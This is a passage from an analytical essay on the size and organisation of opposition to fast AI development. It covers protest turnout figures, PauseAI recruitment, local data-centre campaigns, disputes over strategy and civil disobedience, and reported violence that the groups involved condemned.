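The coalition behind the declaration has by far the widest reach. Hardin lists among its supporters the American Federation of Teachers (about 1.8 million members), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (about 160,000) and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. The Future of Life Institute also announced that it would spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states, about 13 times what PauseAI spent in three years.

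Teachers and actors did not join their unions to slow AI, however, so a union's endorsement is weak evidence of how fast its members think AI should be developed. American screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI, but they made no demands of the companies that develop it. This is typical of how organised workers have dealt with AI so far.

Tristan Harris's "human movement" is even harder to count because it has no membership. Alex McCoy's group Humans First hopes to bring together people with several different worries about AI, so its growth would also be weak evidence of opposition to fast AI development.

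### How many people march

Estimates of turnout at AI protests vary a lot. A volunteer who marched in London on 28 February wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that thousands had taken part. The organisers' figures were far lower. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 in a press release, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. For the march on 21 November, ETV Bharat reported roughly 1,000 people, but the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds".

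| Date | Place | Organisers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | PauseAI | About 20 |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at its peak |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 400 |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen in San Francisco |
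| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, or roughly 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reports that 20 people attended PauseAI's London protest in May 2024. If attendance grew to 1,000 over the following 30 months, it doubled about every five months. If the November march drew only 400, attendance doubled about every seven months.

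*One year of PauseAI UK* describes a hopeful scenario in which the protests keep doubling every seven months until a million people march through Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a global pause. Starting from 1,000 people, that would take ten doublings, or nearly six years. A reader objected that the number of dedicated volunteers would have to keep up, and guessed that the group had five to ten. At the same rate, their number would take about six years to reach 10,000.

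Growth from a very small start is a poor guide to later growth. The early protests could double by attracting a few dozen people who already worried about AI, but later ones have to attract people who have never been to a protest about it. A second group also helped with the February march, so part of the jump from a few dozen people to 300 came from combining two sets of supporters.

The two London marches in late 2026 had different aims. PauseAI's November march called for a pause in developing advanced AI. Pull The Plug's invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, called for regulation and democratic oversight, and listed harms such as misinformation, copyright theft and damage to the environment. According to ETV Bharat, demonstrators wanted a pause in the expansion of data centres. A News reported that Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black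 Lives Matter UK supported the December march. Its crowd was no larger than PauseAI's two weeks earlier.

The American walkouts in October were spread thinly across 50 places. Two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and the same turnout everywhere would have made a national total of about 1,200. Some university campuses may have drawn many more people.

AI is one of the complaints at many other protests. Climate activists from the Sunrise Movement demonstrated outside Sam Altman's house mainly over his support for a Republican budget bill, with data centres and lost jobs as minor themes, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. In San Francisco, Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described a small crowd outside OpenAI chanting against robot wars and surveillance. Counting such protests would make the opposition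 to AI look bigger without showing that more people want slower development.

### What the summer of 2026 did to recruitment

News about AI's dangers brought in recruits much faster than it changed the polls. Around June, PauseAI was getting about 200 volunteer applications a month, or nearly 50 a week. Sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning, according to an article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, on the Croatian site Srednja.hr, also gives the figure of 681 and credits the Guardian.

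The peak was therefore about 14 times the rate in early summer. Over the same months, the share of Americans who said AI was developing too fast stayed within the range of earlier polls. The two kinds of evidence cover different countries, but together they suggest that the events led some people who were already worried to act. Similarly, the Chernobyl accident swelled protests that were already under way in West Germany.

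Much of the rise may have been brief. The article also describes a fourfold jump in sign-ups over August and September. If that compares those two months with early summer, PauseAI gained roughly 1,700 volunteers in total, about two-fifths of them in a single week. Filling in a form is also much easier than turning up. Even 681 sign-ups a week for a year would add only about 35,000 people across the 17 countries where PauseAI now has groups.

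Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that handing out leaflets outside Brixton tube station in London was the easiest it had ever been because people kept coming up to talk. They mostly worried about pupils losing the ability to think and about sloppy work in offices rather than extinction, though he heard the fear of AI "killing everyone" more often from young people.

Da Rui and Fournes had predicted that sudden events would matter. They borrow from the activists Mark and Paul Engler the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind", a surge of participation that briefly lets a movement achieve what was impossible before, but only if it has prepared. PauseAI was not well prepared by its own standards. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, da Rui and Fournes wrote that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could absorb them, and that it needed money to hire more organisers.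 The November march was bigger than February's, so the surge was not wasted, but nobody has published how many of the 681 are still active.

### Data centres

Local campaigns against data centres are better organised than the campaigns for a pause. Scotland has plans for at least 21 data centres. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity, told the Guardian that its list of supporters had grown from 400 to 4,000, more than ten times the membership of Pull the Plug. Kat Jones, the charity's director, calls it "a campaign of nerds", whose supporters study cooling systems and the power grid and file freedom of information requests.

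In the United States, Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centers, counted 142 local groups opposing them in 24 states between May 2024 and March 2025. It found that opposition had contributed to blocking $18 billion in projects and delaying another $46 billion over that period. Delayed projects may still be built, and developers may have had other reasons to hold back. But after these groups won ballot votes in November 2026, there was little doubt that they could affect what companies build.

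Some campaigners want to turn the local fights into a national one. During New York's Climate Week in September 2026, climate groups planned rallies outside the offices of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. Action Network's *Unplug AI Week of Action* lists their complaints, including energy bills, water supplies, pollution and demand for fossil fuels, and calls for moratoria on building data centres. The organisers of one event also asked for a moratorium on AI in schools.

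The free-rider problem partly explains why opposition to data centres is better organised than opposition to frontier AI. In the earlier example, a marcher who stood to gain $1,000 from a slowdown had an expected gain of $0.00001 from marching. If a town's 5,000 residents could stop a data centre together, and each would gain the same $1,000, the expected gain from taking part would be 20 cents, or 20,000 times as much. Most people value an evening at far more than 20 cents, so this gain alone would not bring them to a council meeting. A town's other advantages probably explain the rest, such as neighbours who know one another, a set date for the decision and a council with the power to refuse.

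Opponents of a data centre may be objecting to the building and not to AI. In its June poll for The Economist, YouGov found that 60% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community and 24% would support one. YouGov described data centres as large facilities that house computers for storing and transmitting data, without mentioning AI. When asked about the country as a whole, 48% called new data centres bad and 22% called them good. So at least 12% of Americans would oppose a data centre nearby but did not call new ones bad for the country.

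Most of the opposition is harder to dismiss as local self-interest. Up to four-fifths of those who would oppose a nearby data centre (48 out of 60) may also think that building more is bad for the country. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, opposition to a local data centre and opposition to new ones anywhere in the country differed by only 6 points.

The link to the pace of AI is weaker. In the YouGov poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 25% of Americans both said that and opposed a local data centre. The overlap is probably much larger, but people can hold both views for unrelated reasons. In the August survey on data centres, people raised environmental harm about twice as often as broad distrust of AI.

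A survey experiment could separate objections to data centres from objections to AI. Researchers would describe the same proposed data centre to everyone, with the same noise, water use and effect on bills, but tell some people that it would train new AI models and others that it would store hospital records. If opposition were about equal in both groups, people would be objecting to the building itself. If opposition were much higher in the AI group, the local campaigns would contain many people whom PauseAI could recruit.

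Even so, the local campaigns could unintentionally slow AI development. A company that loses in one county can try another, so scattered refusals mostly raise costs and cause delays. Moratoria across many states would slow development more. Fournes told the Guardian that data centres give people a "very physical, concrete object of protest", which model training does not.

### Extinction first, or everybody's complaints?

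Campaigners disagree about how many other complaints to take on. Pull the Plug and PauseAI marched together in February. Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion and later co-founded Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners need not choose between present harms and future catastrophe. Marchers brought up the environment especially often. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI companies had used artists' work, and one of them had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything".

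Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the climate movement with linking distant risks to immediate harms such as traffic pollution, and with uniting many kinds of groups behind a common goal. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, told the magazine that AI campaigners might learn from the climate movement.

Da Rui and Fournes are warier. They want a movement about catastrophic risk with a single demand, and they warn that allies could pull it off course or that the public could come to see it as opposed to technology. To prevent this, PauseAI requires national groups to follow its main positions and can withdraw their right to use its name. But it also recruits people through other worries. One of its 2026 campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses fear of unemployment to start conversations about extinction.

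One account of the February march said that people who came because of present-day harms ended the day agreeing on a pause "of their own accord". A participant replied that nobody there seemed to have changed their mind. People had listed their concerns at tables, the participant said, and extinction was on the lists because some of them already believed in it before they came. The marchers had also signed up for an event that already demanded a pause, so their agreement would be poor evidence of persuasion whichever account is right.

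The same tension exists inside PauseAI. A director of its Australian branch estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI. If that is true elsewhere, PauseAI is already a broad coalition with a narrow message. That message keeps the demand for a pause clear, but members who joined for other reasons may leave when a politician offers them what they wanted.

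### Marches or meetings?

ControlAI and PauseAI both want governments to restrain frontier AI, and they divide the work. ControlAI takes the argument to legislators, while PauseAI tries to build the public support that would give legislators a reason to act on it. Da Rui and Fournes illustrate the need for that support with a conference PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group but asked for more public backing.

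That is weak evidence, since a politician who would rather not act can always ask for more public support. Sceptics in the AI safety community also doubt that public opinion has much influence on a decision like this one. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries agreed to hold back from human cloning without a strong public campaign, but argue that more pressure is needed this time because companies and governments have far more to gain from AI than they did from cloning.

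The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI's email tool lets a supporter write to a representative in under a minute, and PauseAI France sent an estimated 1,000 emails this way in one campaign. The tool helps with numbers, but such quick emails are weak proof of commitment, and politicians know how these tools work. In Germany, PauseAI has also tried a quieter approach, briefing more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collecting 152 professors' signatures on a call for limits on AI.

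Where these groups work is a bigger problem for both methods. A treaty would need the United States and China, which produce nearly all frontier AI. PauseAI's federation has no organised presence in Asia, and its American namesake is a separate body with its own leaders.

### Breaking the law

Disagreement over civil disobedience has split the movement once. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter and his future Stop AI co-founder met through PauseAI and bonded over direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI later protested at OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's.

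In October 2026, four members of the group Pull the Plug unfurled a banner at a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to address an industry dinner, and staff wrestled them out. One of them, Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never done anything like it, told the Guardian she wanted to show people they were not powerless. A month earlier, another member had stood on a chair at an AI conference and denounced the speakers, and the video got 153,000 likes on Instagram.

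Fournes calls such direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to turn the public against campaigners and to let AI companies call them criminals. Some of Pull the Plug's activists came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, whose road blockades annoyed many people. But the video reached many times more people than any march about AI has drawn, and it took less effort than gathering thousands of marchers. Nobody has measured whether people who saw the video became more or less willing to support a slowdown.

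### Violence

In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. Goldman reports that the man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, including "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said it told him yes, and that he then stopped posting.

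Both groups condemned the attack. Stop AI had a harder time distancing itself from violence, because in November 2025 OpenAI had told staff to stay inside after callers warned police that a Stop AI co-founder was threatening to kill people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and that its present leaders are committed to nonviolence.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. But Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks nonviolent organising matters more after the attack, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

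One suspect's case cannot settle this, because it fits both arguments equally well. He heard warnings of extinction, as Weiss-Blatt would stress, and he seems never to have taken part in the organised work that Sizemore offers as an alternative. A fair test would compare people with the same fears who did and did not join a group, and it would need far more cases than exist.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame attacks on the existence of campaign groups. He thinks ignoring their concerns is more dangerous, and expects violence over AI to become more common. Other attacks in 2026 included gunshots fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for a data centre, and smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

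Violence is as much a practical danger to PauseAI as a moral one. Da Rui and Fournes say a link with violence could be "catastrophic" for the movement, and promise to cut ties publicly with anyone who advocates it. But PauseAI has only a few paid staff and cannot know much about everyone who posts on its public chat server, so the promise gets harder to keep if the group grows quickly.

### Does "unorganised" fit?

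"Unorganised" accurately describes the people who want AI developed more slowly. Da Rui and Fournes call concern about AI widespread and "almost entirely unorganised". They describe PauseAI's community as thousands of supporters and volunteers worldwide. If that meant 10,000 people, all of them American, they would be about one in 17,000 of the 173 million American adults who think AI is developing too fast. Near Three Mile Island, by comparison, 13% of the residents who agreed with the local protest organisation took part in its activities.

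"Unorganised" describes the wider unease about AI less well. Teachers and actors have unions, opponents of data centres have local groups and a record of winning, and British parents have a pact with more than 165,000 signatories. These people are organised around a harm close to them. Campaigners for a slowdown would have to persuade them to adopt that demand too, and some might refuse.

It is much less clear that the majority lacks only an organisation. Groups asking for a pause have existed since 2023, and most people who say "too fast" have not joined one, which is a reasonable sign of weak interest. But a group with $13,000 a year per country cannot have reached many people, so its small size is poor evidence about people who have never heard of it.

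Fournes puts his own chance of success at over 80%. He says PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times the resources. Ten times its average yearly spending would be about $2 million, a quarter of what the Future of Life Institute set aside for advertising in five American states.
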